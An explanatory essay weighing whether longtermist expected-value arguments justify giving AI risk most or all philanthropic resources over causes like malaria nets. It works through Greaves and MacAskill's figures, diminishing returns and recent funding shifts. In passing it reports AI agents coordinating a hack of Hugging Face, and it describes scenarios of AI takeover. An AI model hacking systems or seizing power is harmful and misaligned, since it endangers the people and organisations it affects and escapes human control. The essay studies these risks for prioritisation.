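# Is confidence in long-run effects high enough to put AI far ahead of other causes?

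## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the dangers of advanced AI, by how much good extra money or effort would do in each. Many people who do this belong to effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. A large part of the movement now ranks AI first, and some members think AI should receive most or all of the resources they can direct. The strongest arguments for that position include effects centuries away, which nobody can check.

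A donor with $10 million could choose between two gifts. One would pay for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The other would go to a fund that supports technical research on making AI systems safe, the design of laws and institutions to govern them, and the training of people for both kinds of work.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the charity evaluator's list of the programmes it trusts most, puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 for nets it funded through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024. The expected cost is lower for a newer grant. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving (2026), a large grant-maker, and GiveWell committed $276 million to some 90 million nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects that grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, mostly of children under five, or roughly $4,100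 each. At these rates the donor's $10 million saves between about 1,800 and 2,400 lives. The figures are rough, and GiveWell (2021) rounds its costs up to the nearest $500 because its models are not precise enough to distinguish smaller differences. Still, they rest on many good studies of what nets do and on continuing checks of the programme.

The AI fund has no comparable figure. If its grants work, they prevent a disaster, but the donor may never learn whether the disaster would have happened without them.

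### Marginal dollars, expected value and the long run

A cause is a problem area that can include many different projects, such as global health or making the arrival of advanced AI go well. A donor decides where the marginal dollar goes, meaning the next dollar on top of everything that others have given. GiveWell gives the example of two areas of Nigeria, one of which has more malaria. If earlier donors have already paid for nets in the worse-hit area, a new gift goes to the other one, where each life costs more to save. The charity's average record therefore makes the new gift look better than it is. Similarly, as a funder's whole budget grows, the extra money goes to less cost-effective programmes. GiveWell lowered its bar for funding a programme from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times as it came to expect more money, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion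 Commitment* (2026).

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 100 for certain. Expected value therefore allows the nets and the AI fund to be compared on the same scale. It also means that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit can outweigh a smaller benefit that is certain, which many critics regard as a defect.

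An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, for instance under a tyranny that never ends. It harms both the people alive at the time and everyone who would have lived later. Most of the harm to the later group counts as a long-run effect, meaning one more than about a century ahead.

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025) defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger thesis, which Thornley summarizes in *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism* as the claim that the most important feature of anything people do now is its effect on the far future. Their thesis has an axiological version, about how valuable actions are, and a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Someone could accept the axiological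 version but reject the deontic one, for example because they think people have special duties to those who are suffering now.

Neither form of longtermism settles the donor's choice. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) consider several other ways to help the far future, including saving money for later donors to spend, speeding up economic growth and improving moral values. Someone who cares only about people alive today could still rank AI first, if a catastrophe in the next twenty years seems likely enough and preventable enough.

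### Three strengths of priority

"AI should come first" can mean at least three things: that AI is the best use of the next dollar, that AI should get most resources, or that AI should get nearly all of them. People switch between these claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

A simple model shows the gap. Suppose there are only two causes, AI and global health, and the value of the next dollar to each halves whenever its budget doubles. Let *k* be how many times as much good the next AI dollar would do as the next health dollar if the two budgets were equal. The best division of the money then gives AI *k* dollars for every dollar to health. Suppose also that AI starts with a tenth of health's budget.

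| Claim | What has to be true | Value of *k* it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the best use of the next dollar | An AI dollar does more good at today's budgets | above 0.1 |
| AI should get most resources | An AI dollar still does more good once AI has half the money | above 1 |
| AI should get nearly all (95%) | An AI dollar still does at least as much good once health has only a twentieth of the money | 19 or more |

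The starting budgets and the rate of decline are made up, but the ordering doesn't depend on them much. As long as returns diminish and AI starts with the smaller share, the next-dollar claim is the easiest to establish, and it can be true even if AI would be the worse cause at equal budgets. Someone who thinks *k* lies anywhere from 0.5 to 50 can be sure of the next-dollar claim and can lean towards giving AI most of the money, but has no firm grounds for giving it nearly everything. A strict maximiser of expected value would object that the range should be replaced by its average, which the high values dominate. Whether that is a sound way to treat so wide a range is one of the main disputes.

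Greaves and Tarsney make a similar distinction for longtermism in general. They observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks, in a small set of choices. It is a separate question how many resources the case extends to.

The scale of the decision also matters. The donor with $10 million barely changes the world's AI budget, so the next-dollar claim, if true, is reason enough to put the whole sum into AI. A funder with billions can't reason that way, because its own grants use up the best opportunities. The same is true of a movement deciding what most of its members should do. Anyone who thinks AI-focused work should receive most or all of the next resources at that larger scale gives AI a very strong priority.

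### Four factors in the value of an intervention

How much good an AI dollar does depends on four quantities. In simplified form:

expected value = Δp × V × T × (2q − 1)

Δp is the size of the change the intervention makes to the probability of some outcome, such as human extinction. V is the value at stake for each generation the outcome affects. T is persistence, the number of generations the difference lasts before other events cancel it. The last term reflects confidence in the direction of the effect. If the intervention helps with probability q and otherwise does equal harm, subtracting the probability of harm from the probability of benefit gives q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1.

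Suppose the $10 million lowers the probability of human extinction in the coming decades by one in a million. If the donor counts only the 8 billion people alive today and is certain that the fund's grants help, the gift saves 8,000 lives in expectation, more than three times as many as the nets. If the donor is only 60% sure that the grants help rather than harm, the last term falls to 0.2 and the expected number of lives saved falls to 1,600, fewer than the nets save. Also counting ten future generations of the same size raises that number to 17,600, which puts the AI fund ahead again, provided that no later disaster would have wiped out those generations anyway. At 50% confidence the expected value is zero however many generations the donor counts, and below 50% each added generation increases the expected harm.

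All the numbers in that example are invented, and people who disagree about AI mostly disagree about what should replace them.

- Δp depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant can do about it. The record of long-range forecasting bears on this factor, since nobody can estimate a change in the probability of an event decades away without some ability to foresee such events.
- V and T together carry the argument from astronomical stakes, on which the future could hold vastly more lives than the present. Those who want a case for AI that stands on the next few decades alone drop the later generations and try to win with a larger Δp.
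- T is also open to direct attack. A world that survives one danger faces others, and a good law or institution may not outlast the century.
- q is the factor on which critics of AI safety work concentrate when they argue that it speeds up the technology it means to make safe. Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone has grounds for a number here at all, once every distant consequence counts.

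The fourth problem applies to other causes too. Saving a child's life in the Congo also has consequences in 2200, and nobody knows whether they are good. But money spent on nets still saves 1,800 lives if we ignore those consequences, whereas the astronomical argument for AI depends entirely on long-run effects.

Two disputes concern the overall estimate rather than any single factor. First, when each factor is noisy, the errors multiply, and there is a statistical argument for adjusting the result towards what one would have believed without it. Second, some people accept an estimate as the best available but deny that one should choose by expected value when the probabilities behind it rest on such weak evidence.

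### Where AI stands and where the money goes

As of December 2026, AI agents carry out long stretches of software engineering with little help. In March, Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) to come soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, was running short of tasks hard enough for the newest systems. Agents can also do damage. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days.

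Progress of this kind has moved people and money. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016 while still covering many others. In spring 2025 it turned its active effort to AI, announcing in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would do little or no research on careers in unrelated causes. It described the move as a bet that might not pay off, and added that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. In its May 2026 strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) is firmer, ranking existential-scale problems from advanced AI as the world's most pressing "by a considerable margin", partly because only a few thousand people work on them. It also stresses that it would change course if it stopped believing this, and that it does not take expected value calculations literally.

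Two months later the organisation stopped advertising mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the manager of the job board wrote that transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years and described an "all-hands-on-deck situation". The manager granted that work outside AI remains much more tractable, but judged that urgency and importance outweigh this. The manager also conceded that the decision could be wrong, and pointed to *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025), in which Davis, the head of the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that the evidence behind most comparisons between causes is too weak for anyone to be highly certain which is best.

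In the replies to *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80000_Hours and Bowerman, 2025), the forum version of the announcement, staff member Cody Fenwick claimed only that the organisation's "next marginal efforts" were best spent on AI risks. That is the next-dollar claim, and it is enough for one small organisation to act on. A critic in the same thread, who works full-time on AI and mostly accepts strong longtermism, objected that the movement's central organisations should not commit entirely to a single cause. The two positions are compatible in principle, but they conflict if 80,000 Hours sets the direction for many other people, as the critic believes it does.

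The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn, comes closer to giving AI nearly everything. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations, of which about $9.7 million depended on recipients raising matching money elsewhere. The announcement doesn't split the total by cause, but sorting the 89 grantees by field puts AI at about $29.4 million, or 86%. That share ranges from roughly 82% to 89% depending on how one counts groups that work in two fields. Biosecurity is second at about $2.6 million. The fund's purpose is to secure humanity's long-term survival, so its grants show how AI compares with other catastrophic risks but little about how it compares with malaria.

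Other donors deliberately spread their gifts, through funds such as the Cross-Cause Fund. Coefficient Giving spends heavily on both sides of the donor's choice. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026. In July it also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The grant for the Congo nets, funded partly out of that money, is the largest it has ever made.

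Coefficient Giving tries to equalise the value of the marginal dollar within causes but only sometimes across them, and it still has to divide its budget between different moral outlooks, so the two matching billions don't mean that it judged the causes equally good. It calls the GiveWell billion a "one-off surge", driven mainly by the expectation that much more philanthropic money will arrive in the next few years. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it admits that this money depends on some extremely volatile assets and might not come at all. A secondary reason for the surge is that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the whole world much richer and shrink the need for global health charity, so money set aside for that purpose does more good now than later. 80,000 Hours took a belief in short AI timelines as grounds to stop advertising senior jobs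 in global health, while Coefficient Giving treats the same belief as a reason to spend on global health sooner.

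## The case for putting AI far ahead of other causes

The case for giving AI most or all additional resources starts from the number of people who may live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) develop it in the most detail in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which compares the most good $100 can do within about a century with the good it can do after that. The figures below come from the 2021 working paper, which is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

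Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated nets as their benchmark for near-term good. At about $4,000 per life, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They admit that something more speculative might do better, and they leave out farmed animals to avoid comparing species. GiveWell's newer estimates of roughly $4,100 to $5,500 per life hardly change the result. Their argument needs only one option for improving the far future that does far more good than nets. They also assume that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, and they grant that the argument would fail if later welfare counted even modestly less just for being later.

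### Counting future people

If humanity lasts another million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species, and ten billion people live in each century, then 100 trillion more people (10¹⁴) will live. Greaves and MacAskill call this their restricted estimate. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, and their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the smallest reasonable figure.

The higher estimates come from averaging over possible futures. If humans settled the Solar System, about 10²⁷ of them could live there over time, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of that future adds 10¹⁸ people to the average. A 50% chance that humanity dies out soon has much less effect, since it only halves the average. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) instead bases its estimate of 10¹⁴ future people on a 0.1% chance that humanity survives the billion years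 for which Earth should stay habitable.

The main estimate depends on small chances of space settlement or conscious software. Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with readers who don't want the whole argument to rest on them. The restricted estimate excludes such futures, so it is the better test of the argument.

### From future people to lives per dollar

The number of future people matters to a donor only if actions taken today can still affect them. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. Most gusts have no lasting effect, but a ball that drops into a hole stays there. Human extinction would be permanent in the same way, and they think the goals of powerful AI systems could be nearly as permanent. Greaves and MacAskill describe two bad outcomes. The systems could take over, or a dictator could use them to crush all opposition and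 then hand power to an AI with the same ideology.

They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century. That is far below the 5% median in a survey of AI researchers that they cite. They then estimate that $1 billion, carefully spent, would avert 1% of these catastrophes. The rest is multiplication:

- $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000.
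- $100 is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it lowers the probability by one in a trillion.
- One in a trillion × 10¹⁴ future people = 100 lives.

Spending $100 on bed nets saves 0.025 lives. Spending it on AI work does 4,000 times as much good, equivalent to saving 100 lives. That figure rises to a million lives on the low estimate of future people and a trillion on the main estimate.

At these rates, the donor's $10 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. On the restricted estimate, that saves ten million lives in expectation, compared with about 2,000 if the money went to nets. If the donor counts only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 800, fewer than nets would, so with these inputs AI's advantage depends entirely on counting people who don't exist yet.

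The number of future people, the probability of catastrophe, and the share of catastrophes that $1 billion averts could each be badly wrong. Because the calculation multiplies them, a tenfold overestimate of any one makes the result ten times too high. The table gives the lives saved per $100 of AI work. The same amount spent on nets saves 0.025 lives.

| Estimate of future people | As published | One input 1,000 times too high | Two inputs | All three |
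|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted (10¹⁴) | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Low (10¹⁸) | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Main (10²⁴) | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 |

On the main estimate, AI work is better than nets even if all three inputs are a thousand times too high. On the restricted estimate, it is still four times as good as nets if one input is a thousand times too high, but 250 times worse if two are. Greaves and MacAskill give a similar example of how their argument could fail. If there are 10¹⁴ future people, the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives. They call that combination unreasonable, but accept that this is contentious.

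The inputs could also be too low, but two of them cannot exceed 100%. The risk can rise at most a thousandfold from 0.1%, and the share averted at most a hundredfold from 1%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about how dangerous AI is may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. That is right, but on these numbers only enormous doubts would change the ranking. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million, and accepts the rest of the argument, should still choose AI.

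The argument is much more sensitive to the direction of the effect. On the restricted estimate, a donor who thinks AI grants have a 50.05% chance of helping, and otherwise do equal harm, should still expect them to do four times as much good as nets. At 49.95%, the grants do harm in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

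The least supported input is the share of catastrophes that $1 billion averts. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they list such estimates among the weakest points in their case. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 without anyone being able to tell.

Showing that AI work does more good doesn't show that anyone has to fund it. Greaves and colleagues argue for that further step using the example of a child at a shallow pond. A passer-by doesn't have to ruin their clothes to fetch the child's football, but must wade in if the child is drowning, because so much is at stake and the sacrifice is small. They think choosing between charities is like the drowning case, because one option does vastly more good and the donor gives up little by switching.

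### Why AI and not another long-run cause

Many strong longtermists prioritise reducing existential risk. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Stopping an asteroid or an engineered plague would also raise that probability.

Greaves and MacAskill also estimate the value of work on those threats. On the restricted estimate, $100 saves 0.00003 lives if it goes to asteroid detection and 0.02 if it goes to pandemic preparedness, so AI is the only one of the three that beats nets. That comparison probably shouldn't carry much weight, because AI's lead over pandemics, about 5,000-fold, depends heavily on the assumed costs. A factor of roughly 22 comes from the higher risk they assume for AI. The remaining factor of 250 comes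 from their assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, while removing 1% of the pandemic risk takes $250 billion of spending on health systems in general. They call the pandemic figure very conservative, and well-aimed biosecurity work should cost far less.

Timing is a better reason to choose AI. If the transition to very capable AI comes within years, the chance to shape it may not come again, while the asteroid risk will be much the same in 2100. Greaves and colleagues like the idea of saving money for later donors, but they name the period before advanced AI is widely deployed as one time when the money should be spent.

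AI may also lock in institutions and values for a very long time, since software can copy itself and outlast any machine it runs on. Some philosophers think it is good to improve people's lives but not to create additional happy people, so the absence of future generations harms nobody. They still have a reason to care about lock-in, because in many AI catastrophes a huge population would exist either way, and the catastrophe would affect how well it lives.

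The last reason is that AI safety is neglected. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), spending on it is close to zero percent of world output, and an estimated 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety. Spending has grown fast, though. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was the only major foundation with a focus on the area and spent under $30 million a year on it. It now expects its yearly commitments to pass $1 billion.

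If the value of the next dollar halves each time the budget doubles, growth on that scale cuts the restricted figure from 100 lives per $100 to about 3. In a discussion of *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a commenter guesses that the next dollar does 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar from the first billion, which would leave 1 to 10 lives per $100. In either case, if the original estimate was right, the next dollar for AI does at least 40 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets.

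### Importance and leverage

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, raised a doubt that remains however large the future is. He accepted that AI would probably change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but asked what an Englishman in 1780 could foreseeably have done to make industrialisation go well in a way that would still matter. It is hard to think of anything. Garfinkel's point was that a donor needs leverage, meaning an outcome that could go either way and will then stay as it is, and that even a hugely important development may not offer it.

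He looked for leverage over the distant future in three places. AI might raise the risk of war between great powers, but a war has to be very large before it alters the distant future. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but history has few cases where this happened and anyone could have known what to make permanent. Powerful systems might also cause a disastrous accident, but most of the published arguments relied on thought experiments, such as a machine told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to do so. He still thought AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders" above most other areas, partly because fewer than a hundred people worked on them with a focus on the long term. But he doubted that the arguments were strong enough to settle how large the bet should be.

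Defenders can now point to more specific decisions that somebody has to make about an AI system: which values it gets, who may give it orders, and what stops its owner from using it to seize power. A few companies and governments make most of these decisions, while nobody in 1780 had comparable control over the steam engine. An AI system can also keep pursuing the goals it was given, which no earlier machine could do. There is also more evidence for the accident case, since AI agents have now broken into a real company's systems.

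This is some evidence that the outcome could go either way. It is less clear that donors can tell which grants push it in the right direction, which was the harder half of the problem for the Englishman. MacAskill, who co-wrote the argument for strong longtermism, said in 2025 that if AGI arrives very soon, people will be "flying blind" and will find it harder to steer events for the better. If he is right, AI work can achieve less than its urgency suggests in the futures where it is most urgent.

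### The argument against a portfolio

Investors spread their money because they dislike risk, but a donor who only wants to do the most good in expectation doesn't have that reason and should put each dollar where it is expected to help most. Some longtermists conclude that a portfolio of causes is a mistake. They agree that spreading makes sense when causes are roughly comparable, or when returns fall quickly as a budget grows. But they think AI is so far ahead that it would remain the best option even after its returns had fallen a long way, so nearly all longtermists should work on it.

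Whether that follows depends on how fast returns fall as budgets grow. Suppose the next AI dollar does 4,000 times as much good as the next health dollar, as the restricted estimate implies, and AI's budget is a tenth of health's. If doubling a budget halves the value of the next dollar, the split that does the most good gives AI 99.8% of the combined budget. AI's share drops to 86% if doubling cuts that value to a quarter, and to 61% if doubling cuts it to an eighth, which leaves more than a third for health. On the main estimate of future people, AI's share stays above 99.9% in all three cases.

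Nobody has measured how quickly returns to AI work diminish. They could fall steeply if the field runs short of experienced researchers or of organisations able to use the money, however much remains at stake. Greaves and MacAskill write that neglect is crucial to their argument, and that they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. They claim only that current spending is far below that level. That supports the claim about the next dollar, but it doesn't establish when a whole movement should stop adding money.

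The argument is also weaker when AI is compared with other catastrophic risks. Someone who thinks AI is three times as likely as engineered pandemics to end civilisation, and equally tractable, would favour AI by three to one, rather than thousands to one. If the marginal returns to each cause halve every time its funding doubles, that person should give biosecurity a quarter of the money.

### Do short timelines make other work pointless?

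A separate argument for prioritizing AI is that the arrival of transformative AI will make work on other problems useless. It requires only a belief that transformative AI is close, not astronomical numbers, and it has three versions.

The optimistic argument is that well-behaved superintelligence will cure malaria and end factory farming, so there is little point in working on them now. But a mosquito net lasts about three years, and the children it protects in that time stay alive whatever AI does later. Even after AI invents a cure, people have to pay for it, approve it and deliver it, and politics can stop them at any stage. The hope looks weaker still for factory farming, because an AI that does what most people want might make the farms cheaper and larger. And if AI will solve everything, it may solve AI safety too, so the same argument would also be a reason not to work on AI safety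 now.

In the pessimistic version of the argument, misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters unless someone prevents it. But this risk reduces the expected value of other work only by the probability of doom. If that probability is 10%, a programme whose benefits all come after AI arrives keeps 90% of its expected value. Similarly, people have lived with some risk of nuclear war for decades and still think diseases are worth treating.

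A third version is that there will be so much upheaval that any plan made today will become obsolete, so it is better to save money until things settle. But plans for AI safety and regulation are at least as vulnerable to that upheaval as other plans. Experts also drift away from fields that stop funding them. Predictions of total upheaval have been wrong before. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, a return to barbarism or a single world government.

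These replies refute the claim that other work is useless, but AI could still cut the value of many projects by half or more. That has to be judged project by project, and some projects would become more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons matter more if AI makes it easier to learn how to make those weapons.

People who favour AI can object more simply that, even if nets and animal campaigns will do as much good as ever, AI matters so much more that it should come first. This is plainly right for anyone who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's figures. If AI made nets worthless nine times out of ten, its lead on the restricted estimate would grow from 4,000 times to 40,000 times, and AI would come first either way. But for someone who rejects those figures, short timelines alone don't make AI a very strong priority, because most of the good that nets do comes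 soon.

### MacAskill's wider list

A donor convinced by this case still has to decide what counts as AI work. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, argues that effective altruists have defined it too narrowly. He wants the movement to work on every aspect of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. His list includes the welfare and rights of AI systems that may be conscious, the character an AI should have (such as when it should simply obey and when it should act on its own values), AI-driven persuasion, coups carried out with AI, and the governance of space.

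He thinks these and similar problems together matter at least as much as technical alignment and biosecurity. One reason is that survival alone doesn't make a good future. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* describes MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that the best futures are a very narrow target, which a society could miss by committing a moral catastrophe, as earlier societies did with slavery.

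The new areas are also much more neglected than AI safety. Fellowships steadily train people for AI safety, and MacAskill says some employers offer starting packages of around $1 million a year, while hardly anyone is training to work on AI welfare or coups. He suggests that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly on problems outside its established causes, rising to 30% or more. But these fields still have few organisations that could employ anyone. He compares them to work on AI takeover in about 2014, and expects most people to follow other careers until the fields are ready.

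The proposal only partly supports putting AI far ahead of other causes. It gives donors more to fund within AI, since those who run out of good safety grants can turn to neglected related questions. But MacAskill keeps global health and factory farming on his list, and he rejects going "all in", partly because better-than-human AI may not arrive within ten years. He also admits that his main arguments will seem weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then be almost all that matters.

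Garfinkel warned in his talk that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, it should suspect itself of motivated reasoning. The reasons have changed since 2018, when the standard worry was a single system that suddenly outgrew human control. But AI has also changed a great deal, and we would expect people who were paying attention to find new reasons. Still, each new reason needs its own estimate of what a dollar achieves, and none has even a rough figure like the one Greaves and MacAskill gave for AI safety.

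MacAskill doesn't think his proposal depends much on longtermism. He argues that the transition would be so fast and sweeping that ordinary concern for future generations is enough. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, doesn't require longtermism.

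## The case for AI work based on the next few decades

About 8.3 billion people are alive now, and an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill or disempower most of them. A donor who gives no weight to people born later might still have enough reason to put AI first, depending on how much a given sum lowers the chance of catastrophe.

### What $1 billion would have to achieve

GiveWell estimates that its four top charities save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (bed nets). At $5,500 per life, $1 billion saves about 182,000 lives. To match that, $1 billion of AI work must lower the chance that everyone dies by 182,000 ÷ 8.3 billion, which is 0.0022 percentage points, or about one in 46,000. Matching vitamin A supplements takes 0.0034 percentage points. If these charities received an extra $1 billion, their cost per life saved would probably rise, so AI work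 could match them with a smaller reduction in risk.

Counting lives saved ignores how many years each person has left. Nets mostly save children under five, who may have 60 years ahead of them. The average victim of a global catastrophe would lose fewer. Shulman and Thornley's figures for the United States imply about 44 years each, and using that number for the whole world raises the bar for AI work by about a third. The bar rises further if the catastrophe comes later. If it comes in 20 years, people alive today will have already lived many of their remaining years, and will lose perhaps 25 each on average.

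A catastrophe could also kill only some people. The table shows by how many percentage points $1 billion of AI work must reduce the probability of a catastrophe.

| What the AI work prevents | To match nets | To match vitamin A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, counting lives | 0.0022 | 0.0034 |
| Everyone dies soon, counting years of life | 0.0030 | 0.0047 |
| Everyone dies in 20 years, counting years lost by people alive today | 0.0053 | 0.0083 |
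| Five billion people die, counting lives | 0.0036 | 0.0057 |
| One person in ten dies, counting lives | 0.022 | 0.034 |

How much to count disempowerment without mass death is a further judgement. Someone who thinks that permanent rule by an AI system or a dictator would destroy half the value of everyone's remaining life should double the first row.

### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe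 within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear safeguards, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

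- A catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1, or 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life, meaning what people will pay for many small cuts in risk that add up to one life saved, at $11.8 million, with a range that starts at about $7 million. The low figure makes the lives worth $1.27 trillion.
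- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

This benefit is well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the programme passes even if only their lives are counted. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the main value of a statistical life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate. A stricter test values each year of healthy life at $100,000. On the cautious assumptions, the benefit is then $412 billion, barely enough to cover the cost. At the older medical threshold of $50,000, the programme as a whole fails, but Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated and think many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

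Shulman and Thornley arrive at the 0.1 points by judgement. They ask the reader to imagine all the worlds that fit our present evidence, and they find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They don't say how much of this comes from the AI work, which makes up at most $10 billion of the $320 billion they itemise. Most of the money goes to pandemic defences, for which they have a second argument. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century, and preventing those would already justify the cost, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes to support the AI spending.

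Passing this test is also much easier than beating bed nets. If each catastrophe kills 5 billion people, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, about 15 times the cost of saving one with nets. A cut of 0.5 points would still cost $16,000 per life. The US government can reasonably pay such prices, since it values an American life in the millions of dollars, but a donor who counts everyone equally has cheaper options. The AI part could be much better value than the rest. If it produced a share of the 0.1 points in proportion to AI's share of the risk, it would save lives for about $3,600 each, slightly better than nets, but nothing in the analysis shows that it would produce that share.

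Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models only the risk from AI and also leaves out future generations. In the baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. With a life valued at $10 million, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones drew the inputs at random 10 million times, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

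The zeros arise because spending is worth starting only if ξ × T × W is greater than 1. ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is a fifth as effective, or the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls below 1 and the best policy is to spend nothing.

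At the rate in Jones's baseline, spending on AI risk would be poor value for a global health donor. Spending a year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, so $1 billion lowers it by about 0.00001 points, roughly a two-hundredth of the reduction needed to match malaria nets. A well-chosen grant may achieve far more than the average dollar of such a large programme. But even if rich countries should spend much more on AI risk, it doesn't follow that a donor should move money from malaria to AI.

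### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from about 0.1% to 50%, partly because they refer to different events. The most quoted figure comes from a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median of around 50% on a similar question, but people who attend such events are not a random sample.

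*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects estimates from prominent individuals of the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put it at 20% in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put it at 10–25%. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models answered the survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Models learn from much the same text, so their agreement adds little to the human estimates.

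Some alarming estimates are for disasters much smaller than human extinction. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, about 0.01% of humanity, or $100 billion in damage.

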